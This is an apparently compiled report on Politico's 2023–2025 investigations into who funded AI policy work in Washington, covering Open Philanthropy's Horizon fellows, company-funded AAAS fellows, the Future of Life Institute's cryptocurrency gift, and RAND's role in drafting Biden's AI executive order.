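# Politico's reporting on AI safety and industry lobbying in Washington, 2023 to 2025

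## Politico's coverage and the two sides in Washington

Politico is an American news organisation that covers government and politics, largely for people who work in them. In October 2023 its reporter Brendan Bordelon began publishing investigations into who was paying to shape American policy on artificial intelligence. The earliest stories traced money from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with ties to effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good), to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Later stories covered the companies and investors campaigning against strict rules, and by August 2025 Politico was covering the AI industry's new election committees. A Senate inquiry cited the October 2023 story, and other outlets repeated its account of the law, including a mistake.

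### The newsroom, the newsletters and the stories

Politico started in the Washington area in 2007, and the German publisher Axel Springer bought it in 2021. Anyone can read its news stories on its website. It also sells Politico Pro, a subscription service for lobbyists, companies and government offices that have to follow legislation closely. Many lobbyists, and many of the staff they lobby, therefore read Politico's stories about lobbying.

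Besides its investigations, Politico publishes newsletters on technology and lobbying. Morning Tech is a daily digest of technology policy, which a Politico job advertisement described as "scoop-driven" and aimed at policymakers. Digital Future Daily carries longer pieces on how technology changes politics, and Influence covers the lobbying industry, including new clients, hires and job moves.

Bordelon joined Politico in January 2022 to write Morning Tech, after almost five years at National Journal (Ahmed, 2022, *Bordelon to join Politico to anchor "Morning Tech" newsletter*). Emily Birnbaum then covered tech lobbying at Politico. She left for Bloomberg after 15 months on that beat, Talking Biz News reported, and Bordelon later took up the same subject. Politico had done some of this reporting before AI became a large political issue. In October 2021, Birnbaum and a co-author reported that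 tech companies were hiring away congressional staff, and in December 2022, Alex Thompson reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration.

The 2023 and 2024 investigations below all ran as open news stories, so their findings come from those articles, not from Morning Tech. The dates are Politico's own. Some other lists give dates a day late, such as 16 December for the story about RAND, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government.

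| Date | Story | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2023 | "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington" | Open Philanthropy's money behind AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks |
| 30 October 2023 | "The politics of Biden's vast new AI order" | The politics of the executive order Biden signed that day |
| 3 December 2023 | "Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants …" | Money from Google, Microsoft and other companies behind another group of congressional fellows |
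| 15 December 2023 | "Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order" | RAND's part in the order |
| 26 December 2023 | "Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank" | Lawmakers' objections to a planned research award |
| 30 December 2023 | "When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington" | The culture clash between effective altruists and the capital's tech-policy circles |
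| 25 January 2024 | "The campaign to take down the Biden AI executive order" | Opposition to the order, by Mohar Chatterjee and Bordelon |
| 23 February 2024 | "AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying" | Safety groups that began to lobby directly |
| 12 May 2024 | "In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand" | The industry campaign against strict rules |
| August 2025 | Reports on the AI super PACs | New committees preparing to spend on elections |

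### What Washington was deciding

When the first of these stories came out, Congress had passed no general law on AI and employed few people with the training to write one. It had stopped funding its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. House offices also had 3,040 fewer staff in 2015 than in 1979, according to Brookings Institution figures cited in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. A technically skilled fellow whose salary someone else pays is attractive to an office short of staff and expertise.

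The most ambitious proposal was licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission to build the most advanced models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a licensing or registration system to Congress in May 2023. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told the Los Angeles Times in *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) that lawmakers should ask how any company's suggestion would affect its profits. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in which an independent body would license the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. That same month, Bordelon reported on a "light-touch" alternative from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

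Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, began with listening sessions. At the first of his AI forums, in September 2023, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives met senators behind closed doors. Hawley called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age", as Confino (2023) reported in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*.

The White House moved faster. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. By the following April, the administration said it had completed more than 100 actions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted that the agencies had hired only 150 people into AI roles in that time,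 and asked who had done the work. The committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, describes letters to four agencies about staff on temporary loan from outside organisations.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in 2025, and Congress tried and failed twice that year to block state AI laws. Overriding state law with federal law is known as preemption, but the first attempt was a moratorium that would have frozen state AI rules for up to ten years without setting a federal standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the budget bill. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, attributes that margin to bad drafting and the awkward rules of the budget process, and warns against reading it as near-unanimous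 support for state regulation. This is a concession against the centre's own interest, because it opposed the moratorium. House Republican leaders tried again in November, with the annual defence bill as the likely vehicle. After that failed too, Trump signed an executive order challenging state AI regulation, Quartz reported.

### Three camps

Accounts of these fights often set "AI safety" against "accelerationists", a label for people who want faster development and light regulation. Many companies on that side do not call themselves accelerationists. This division also leaves out a group whose members made much of the criticism in Politico's 2023 coverage.

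Some people in the debate worry mainly about existential risk, the chance that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Open Philanthropy was their most important funder. Its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Open Philanthropy paid to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government, and partly funded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* mentioned Politico's reporting on this network in both Washington and London.

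Others care most about near-term harms, such as bias, loss of privacy and copyright infringement by systems already in use. They include Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies audits of AI systems, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped to write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Both criticised the Open Philanthropy network in the October story, arguing, in Politico's summary, that talk of long-term danger would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". They wanted more regulation of the companies, and sooner. Tim Stretton of POGO, who works on government ethics and belonged to neither camp, also criticised the fellowships because he objected to the conflict of interest.

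Companies and investors including IBM, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz oppose strict rules. Some of their people reject the idea of existential risk outright. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous". The camp's membership has changed over time. OpenAI's chief executive was recommending licences in 2023. Two years later its president, Greg Brockman, was backing Leading the Future, a political network campaigning against AI laws, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*.

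The camps also use one another's arguments. Raji told Politico that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies", because only a few large firms could meet its terms, and The New American repeated the remark. Cruz wanted less regulation where Raji wanted more, but he made a very similar argument in a July 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He wrote that Biden's order would protect powerful and established AI companies, and he cited Bordelon's October story.

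Later accounts left out much of this. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), in Fortune's newsletter, presented the fellowships as "Silicon Valley forces" working on government from the inside, then went straight on to the lobbying budgets of Amazon and Apple. Cruz's announcement had "Big Tech" in its title. A grantmaker that wants frontier models (the most capable of their time) to be licensed is pushing Congress in the opposite direction from a company that lobbies against licences. Linking the two sides still has some basis, since Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out.

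### How outside money reaches policy, and what the public can see

The AI industry's 2025 operation used both super PACs and 501(c)(4)s, nonprofits named after a section of the tax code. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate with them. Two 2010 court rulings made this possible. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend independently on elections, and in *SpeechNow*, an appeals court lifted the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(4) may do political work as long as that is not its main purpose, and it generally need not name its donors publicly. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the original donors often remain undisclosed.

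Firms and organisations that lobby Congress or the executive branch file quarterly reports with the client's name, the amount spent or earned, and the bills and issues involved. The reports do not show whether a client supported or opposed a bill, or which lawmakers its lobbyists met. Axios' *AI+ Government* used such filings to report that Anthropic had hired three new lobbying firms in a matter of weeks, one of them with mostly health care clients. Lazzaro put federal lobbying spending by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million in 2022. Quartz, using a count by the watchdog Issue One, reported $50 million for a group of tech and AI companies in the first nine months of 2025. The two figures cover different companies, so they do not establish a trend.

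Lobbying disclosure rules mostly don't cover grants. A foundation that pays for a think tank's research or a fellow's salary is not lobbying in the legal sense, so it files no lobbying report on the payment. Anyone following Open Philanthropy's money had to use its published list of grants, nonprofits' tax returns, and the paperwork on fellows.

For fellows in Congress, that paperwork depends on the chamber. The House normally forbids private payment for official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) exempts fellows in established mid-career education programmes if the arrangement gives no undue advantage to special interests and the fellow's duties bring the sponsor no direct or indirect benefit. House offices need not report publicly who is paying. In the Senate, the supervising senator must file a public report on anyone with an outside salary who works eight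 or more hours a week for more than four weeks. The form, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), has boxes for the sponsor's name and the rate of pay, and the supervisor must renew it every quarter.

In practice the Senate's records have been patchy. POGO examined 442 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018 and found that about 14 percent did not name the source of the money. It also checked fellows' names from two large programmes against the files. Only 30 percent of 230 Senate placements through the American Association for the Advancement of Science between 2008 and 2018 had both required forms, as did 26 percent of 89 through the American Political Science Association. These figures predate the AI fellowships, so they don't measure how well the people in Bordelon's stories complied. More importantly here, the form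 records the organisation that pays the fellow, but the rule doesn't require anyone to disclose who funds that organisation. POGO's example was an Asian Pacific American institute whose fellows correctly listed it as their sponsor, although the programme's funders included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. A Senate form could likewise correctly name Horizon without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

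Politico's October story gave a different legal basis for the arrangement, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which in Lazzaro's retelling lets nonprofits pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". The Washington Examiner repeated the point in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The statute supports this for federal agencies but not for congressional offices. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, the head of a "Federal agency" may take on an employee of a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The definition of "Federal agency" covers the executive branch, the courts and a short list of legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but not the offices of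 senators and representatives or congressional committees. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, though a senator's personal staff would be an unusual addition.

The Act covers a nonprofit's fellow at the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security, so Cruz had a sound basis for asking four executive agencies how they had used it. Anyone on loan to an agency under the Act is subject to the main federal conflict-of-interest laws. A fellow in a Senate office works under the Senate's ethics rules instead, and in Congress the safeguard against conflicts of interest is largely the supervising office's judgement about which work to assign.

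## What grant and salary records showed about AI fellows and nonprofits

Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows through Horizon. In October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation. Richard Blumenthal, who had published his licensing framework a month earlier, had a fellow who came to the Senate straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows were also at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, RAND, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

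Much of this was already public. Horizon's website listed placements, and its biography of Blumenthal's fellow mentioned the OpenAI job. Politico's contribution was to report the placements alongside their funding. Lazzaro's claim in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" went further than the evidence.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first group of fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had no nonprofit at the time, so Open Philanthropy hosted the project while he ran it. Horizon then became a separate organisation. Most of its fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Its other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine told Politico that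 the total of its current support for Horizon was "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

Think tanks received much more. CSET got $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, together more than thirty times the first Horizon grant. RAND got $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, to spend as its chief executive, Jason Matheny, saw fit. The Center for a New American Security received several grants, including one in 2020 for its researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing. This doesn't show that the money changed Scharre's mind, because a funder may choose researchers whose views it likes. RAND and CSET said that donors had no say over their findings, and CSET added that some of its researchers concentrated on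 AI's present harms.

### Company money behind the AAAS fellows

Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a programme that AI companies themselves partly funded. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has funded science fellows in government for 50 years, had just sent six AI fellows to the Senate. They worked for Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Senate Banking Committee. Two had previously worked at big tech firms. According to AAAS, about 35 percent of the programme's money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, and the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals.

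The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. Over dinner in July 2023, Mundie told the head of AAAS that its next regular class would not start until September 2024, leaving Congress without AI specialists until then. He then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies in question, and contributed a small amount of his own money. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative. OpenAI agreed that he had not acted for the company, and Microsoft declined to comment. AAAS said no company had any say in choosing the fellows or their offices.

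The funding was unusual for AAAS. Its main fellowship programme placed more than 270 scientists and engineers that year, mostly with money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. None of the five companies contributed to that programme, and Google and OpenAI had never given AAAS a grant before. The companies paid only for fellows who worked on AI, while Congress was considering how to regulate it.

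Horizon also gave the AAAS programme $150,000, which Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds". Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of grant records, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress, another congressional fellowship. When Politico asked about conflicts of interest, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to AAAS and TechCongress as other groups that pay for tech fellows, and Horizon helped to fund both groups at some point. TechCongress stopped taking corporate money, and its founder, Travis Moore, said it was a "red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI.

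### The conflict-of-interest argument

Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws from which their backers could gain. The AAAS programme is the simpler case under this rule, and Stretton compared it to Bank of America or Chase paying for staff on the Banking Committee. The five companies had an obvious financial stake in AI rules, although they did not all want the same ones. OpenAI's chief executive had recommended licences, while IBM opposed strict rules. The argument is less direct for Horizon because the money originally came from a grantmaker.

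Open Philanthropy had long wanted Washington to address catastrophic risks from future AI. Levine did not deny this, but said many of the organisation's AI policy grantees did not share those concerns. Horizon said it did not adopt its donors' aims. Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes.

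An early recruitment document partly supports both sides. In the document, last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and in technology's long-term effects. It added that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the wording about shared interests. Applicants could see from the earlier text what the funder cared about, and that probably influenced who applied.

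David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected an attempt to hide the source of the money. He imagined AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby group, paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation. Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship under its own name, which counts against his suspicion. Skaggs also called for full disclosure of fellows' backing. Horizon's position was weaker on this point because it would not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

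The argument also requires that fellows work on the policies their funder cares about. Open Philanthropy wrote on its web page that they would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress. Photographs show at least two Horizon fellows at the closed Senate AI forum in September 2023. Politico asked each office what its fellow did.

| Office | Fellow | Reply to Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | AI; attended the forum | The senator decides policy, and the fellow always works under senior staff |
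| Rounds | AI; attended the forum | No response |
| Young | Biosecurity | Limited involvement in AI policy; more focused on the senator's work for a national biotechnology commission |
| Blumenthal | AI; previously at OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan; the senator makes his own decisions |
| House Science Committee | AI | Works under the direction of policy staff |
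| Senate Commerce Committee | AI; later a permanent employee | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research |

Several of these replies were about who makes the decisions, but Stretton objected to fellows drafting laws and briefing lawmakers at all, even under close supervision. The replies about Young's fellow and the Commerce Committee's are more informative, because they describe people who spent little of their time on AI regulation. Young's fellow was still working within Open Philanthropy's interests, since biosecurity is one of the catastrophic risks it pays people to study. Other fellows worked on subjects closer to the critics' concerns, including, in one of Zwetsloot's examples, auditing AI tools for equity.

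The charge of financial gain rests on Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A year earlier, Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz runs, and Asana and OpenAI shared a board member. Moskovitz also took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once lived with her brother Dario, who runs the company.

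Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an equity investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Those answers were mostly about personal profit, but the family tie or the board seat could affect someone's judgement even without it. Stretton overstated the case when he said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy had close ties to two AI companies, but it was a grantmaker, and much of the industry opposed the rules its grantees favoured.

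### Whether licensing helps the largest firms

Even with those ties, the charge of financial gain fails if the rules would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji thought licensing would entrench them, since few rivals could meet its terms. Levine argued that rules aimed at frontier models would instead put special costs on companies that already have vast resources, and would spare start-ups and independent researchers because they build less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian disagreed, telling Bordelon that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies.

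Raji and Levine were partly talking about different competitors. Under a rule confined to frontier models, a start-up making a small specialised model would need no licence, and it might gain slightly if OpenAI had to spend more on compliance. A start-up trying to train a frontier model would need a licence, and the cost would be a greater burden for it than for OpenAI. Levine's reply leaves out this second group, which is the best placed to challenge the leading firms. How many challengers the licence would deter depends on its terms, and it would deter few if getting it cost far less than training the model.

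The two companies publicly disagreed about licensing. Altman favoured it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners". Clark's remark makes it harder to argue that Open Philanthropy's friends at Anthropic were hoping for licensing, but it does not refute Raji, because a company can misjudge or hide its interests.

### The Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency gift

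The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wanted licensing, and it had far more money than Horizon. FLI, whose 2023 open letter called for a pause in advanced AI research, had about two dozen employees. *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, March 2024) reported that Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, had given FLI a large amount of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021. FLI disclosed the gift in a European Union transparency filing, valuing it at €603 million. Its spokesperson, Ben Cumming, gave the final value as $665.8 million. Tax documents show that FLI had only $2.4 million at the start of 2021.

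FLI spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023, or about 0.03 percent of the gift. Cumming said that FLI, as a charity, could spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying, and that it had moved the "vast majority" of the money to other nonprofits that manage assets and to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants. The gift's size is therefore a poor measure of FLI's lobbying. FLI's grants may matter more, because four groups that had received its money were advising the US government's AI Safety Institute. Jaan Tallinn, an FLI board member and donor who co-founded Skype, had also said he would focus on regulation and perhaps hire lobbyists.

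Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, made an objection similar to Raji's. She said licensing, and the limits on open-source models that FLI favours, could protect the leading firms from smaller rivals. Cumming rejected this and said FLI's efforts "pale in comparison" with what big technology companies spend fighting regulation.

Two years later, Buterin himself became a critic. In a post on X in March 2026, he wrote that Shiba Inu's creators had sent him the coins unasked, to advertise a connection with him. He sold some, then gave half of the rest to FLI and half to CryptoRelief, which spent part of its share on medical infrastructure in India. According to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI …* (Malwa, 2026), Buterin expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million for the coins because the market for them was so thin. By his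 estimate, it raised about $500 million in cash. That is well below Cumming's figure, which measured the value of the gift instead.

Buterin said FLI had first shown him a plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work on peace and on helping people establish the truth. It later turned to political and cultural campaigning, arguing, by his account, that AI was advancing quickly and someone had to counter the companies' lobbying budgets. Buterin feared that such campaigns would produce solutions "both authoritarian and fragile", according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* His example was FLI's work on building refusals into AI models and DNA-making equipment. He wrote that people can get around such safeguards, and that relying on them could lead to a ban on open-source AI and then to support for one trusted company's global dominance. He still praised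 a recent FLI-backed declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI.

Buterin's worry about a single dominant company resembles Mitchell's, but he does not share her doubts about existential risk. In 2023 he wrote that AI could conceivably "end humanity for good". So some people who take the danger seriously also fear that strict rules will concentrate power.

### Horizon after 2023

Tax filings show that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, the Washington Examiner reported in late 2025. Horizon had spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. It may have been running its own affairs, as Zwetsloot said, but it still depended heavily on its first backers.

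Horizon's funding has since become harder to trace. Its largest listed grants in 2024 were $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, so the filings name them and not the people who recommended the grants. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to a June 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs. That policy would exclude the kind of company funding that AAAS accepted.

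The programme has also grown. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, counted more than 50 placements and found that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on their careers. Fellows now earn from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to a 2026 listing at Rutgers. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a senior level that Horizon added that year for people with 12 or more years' experience, who will typically lead projects and advise senior decision-makers.

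Congress still has few AI experts of its own. Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is …*, that no House member appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI, though Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire someone. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute broadly approves of outside fellowships, but he asked in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* why Congress should rely on the private sector for expertise when it can hire people itself.

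By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that fellows' views vary widely, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped shape the bill.

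Two years earlier, Blumenthal's office had given Politico no clearer answer about his licensing plan. Grant and salary records can show who paid a fellow and which office the fellow joined. Proving that the fellow changed a bill would require drafts, emails or a witness from inside the office, and neither Politico nor the Examiner produced such evidence for these two proposals.

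## What documents and interviews showed about RAND and effective altruism

On 15 December 2023, Bordelon reported that RAND researchers had helped the White House write the executive order Biden signed that October. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. The article extended the coverage to the text of a policy, after the fellowship stories had shown who worked in which office.

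Politico described RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, as "well-known effective altruists", according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. Both joined RAND in 2022 from the Biden White House, where they had worked together on science policy and national security.

### RAND's part in the order

In a September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the executive order, that RAND had helped draft it. Citing Politico, Cruz added that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on Section 4, which covers safety and security.

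The charge of improper influence came from an AI researcher whom Politico did not name. The researcher said RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation" by acting as "the initial recommender for key provisions". Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, repeated the remark. Matheny's acknowledgement is good evidence that RAND was involved, but the researcher's remark is an interpretation of that involvement, and readers could not tell how much of the drafting the researcher had seen.

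RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technologies, told VentureBeat that Politico had written with a "conspiratorial tone" about something RAND had done for decades: "It is literally what we do." He said that neither he nor his centre had worked directly on the order or known about it.

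### What Section 4 required

The disputed reporting rules are in Section 4.2, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could also do serious harm (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

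Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance for those tests, companies had to report any they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, use software to influence events, or copy itself. Most of these dangers match the catastrophic risks that Open Philanthropy pays people to study. The list, which was a small part of the order, did not include bias or copyright.

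*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) presented six proposals to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed the AI executive order. Three of them largely overlap with Section 4.2 of the order.

| Subject | Alstott's proposal | Section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Owners report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report their existence, location and computing power; Commerce proposes rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
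| Security of frontier models | Developers must guard against theft, perhaps for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers report their security measures, with the same 10²⁶ threshold |
| Safety testing | Independent assessors check models before and during training and before release; unsafe models could be held back | Developers report their red-team results; no power to hold back a model |

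The order and Alstott's testimony are unlikely to share the 10²⁶ figure by coincidence, but that doesn't prove the figure began with RAND. Alstott may have been describing a number already under discussion at the White House. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological data, and Alstott's testimony contains nothing similar.

Cruz told Matheny that the order had adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations. This overstates the match, because Alstott had compared his safety assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The government can stop a launch under that review, which is much more power than the order gave it by requiring reports.

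Bordelon's October story had already disclosed an email from April 2023 in which Alstott offered a licensing proposal. The email is better evidence of Alstott's aims than any account of RAND's connections, since it shows a RAND researcher promoting a specific policy six months before the order. Comparing the proposal with the order also shows the limits of RAND's success, since Section 4.2 required companies to inform the government but not to get its permission.

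### Technical help or a new policy

Government departments often ask outsiders to help write technical rules, and RAND manages four federally funded research centres that advise on national and homeland security. If White House staff had already decided that developers should report large training runs, and asked RAND where to set the threshold, then RAND was giving technical help. If RAND first proposed the reporting requirement, it originated the policy, and its funders' priorities matter much more.

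According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz treated this as an attempt to play down the written drafts. But by the unnamed researcher's distinction, making the first recommendation is more serious than drafting a rule that officials have already chosen, so RAND's answer matters more than Cruz seems to have noticed.

Nevo said the provisions on protecting model weights were already among the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House, which is one reason to doubt that RAND originated everything in Section 4. Those commitments would explain officials' interest in security, but not the reporting thresholds.

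Technical choices can also decide whom a rule affects, so someone who was only helping with the details of the order could still have determined which models it covered. Alstott told senators that the order's threshold for general-purpose models, 10²⁶ operations, was several times more than any AI system had used. No general-purpose model then in existence would therefore have met it.

Dated drafts, or an account from the officials who received them, could show who first proposed the reporting rules. Matheny and Alstott would still be hard to classify, because they held White House technology posts until 2022 and may have helped shape the priorities RAND later advised on.

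### Interviews about effective altruists

Bordelon's story of 30 December 2023 relied more on interviews. It described a culture clash between effective altruists and the people who already worked on technology policy in Washington, and it left some of the critics unnamed. The story included the descriptions "cult" and "epic infiltration", and remarks about effective altruists' housing and relationships.

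A reporter can check where people live or work, but "cult" is a judgement about how a group behaves, and people who know the group well may disagree about it. "Infiltration" implies a concealed plan, which would need separate evidence, and Horizon's public list of placements counts against it.

Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how one professional group sees another. An account is more credible if several people who don't know each other describe the same behaviour, but readers cannot check for this when the speakers are unnamed. Anonymity may protect someone who has to keep working with the people they describe, but it can also hide a rival's interest. Even an accurate account of where effective altruists live and whom they date would not show that they had caused an agency or a senator's office to change a policy.

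The day before Politico's RAND story, VentureBeat published an article on protecting model weights that quoted Nevo and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton. Its reporter then searched the Effective Altruism Forum and found that the researchers who wrote the RAND study in the article had strong ties to the movement. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the study, and Clinton ran a book club for effective altruists interested in information security. An unnamed policy expert told the reporter that anyone not looking for the movement's influence was "missing the story".

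Nevo said that until recently, effective altruists were one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them. This is a good answer to the suggestion that every tie is evidence of coordination. But it also partly supports the critics' concerns, because if most of the available experts came from one community, officials looking for outside advice on these risks would mostly have heard that community's views.

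### Letters from Congress

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the agency's new AI Safety Institute, which planned to fund outside research. Politico reported the letter on 26 December as a warning over a grant to RAND. Politico had published its RAND story the day after the lawmakers wrote, so the story cannot have prompted the letter.

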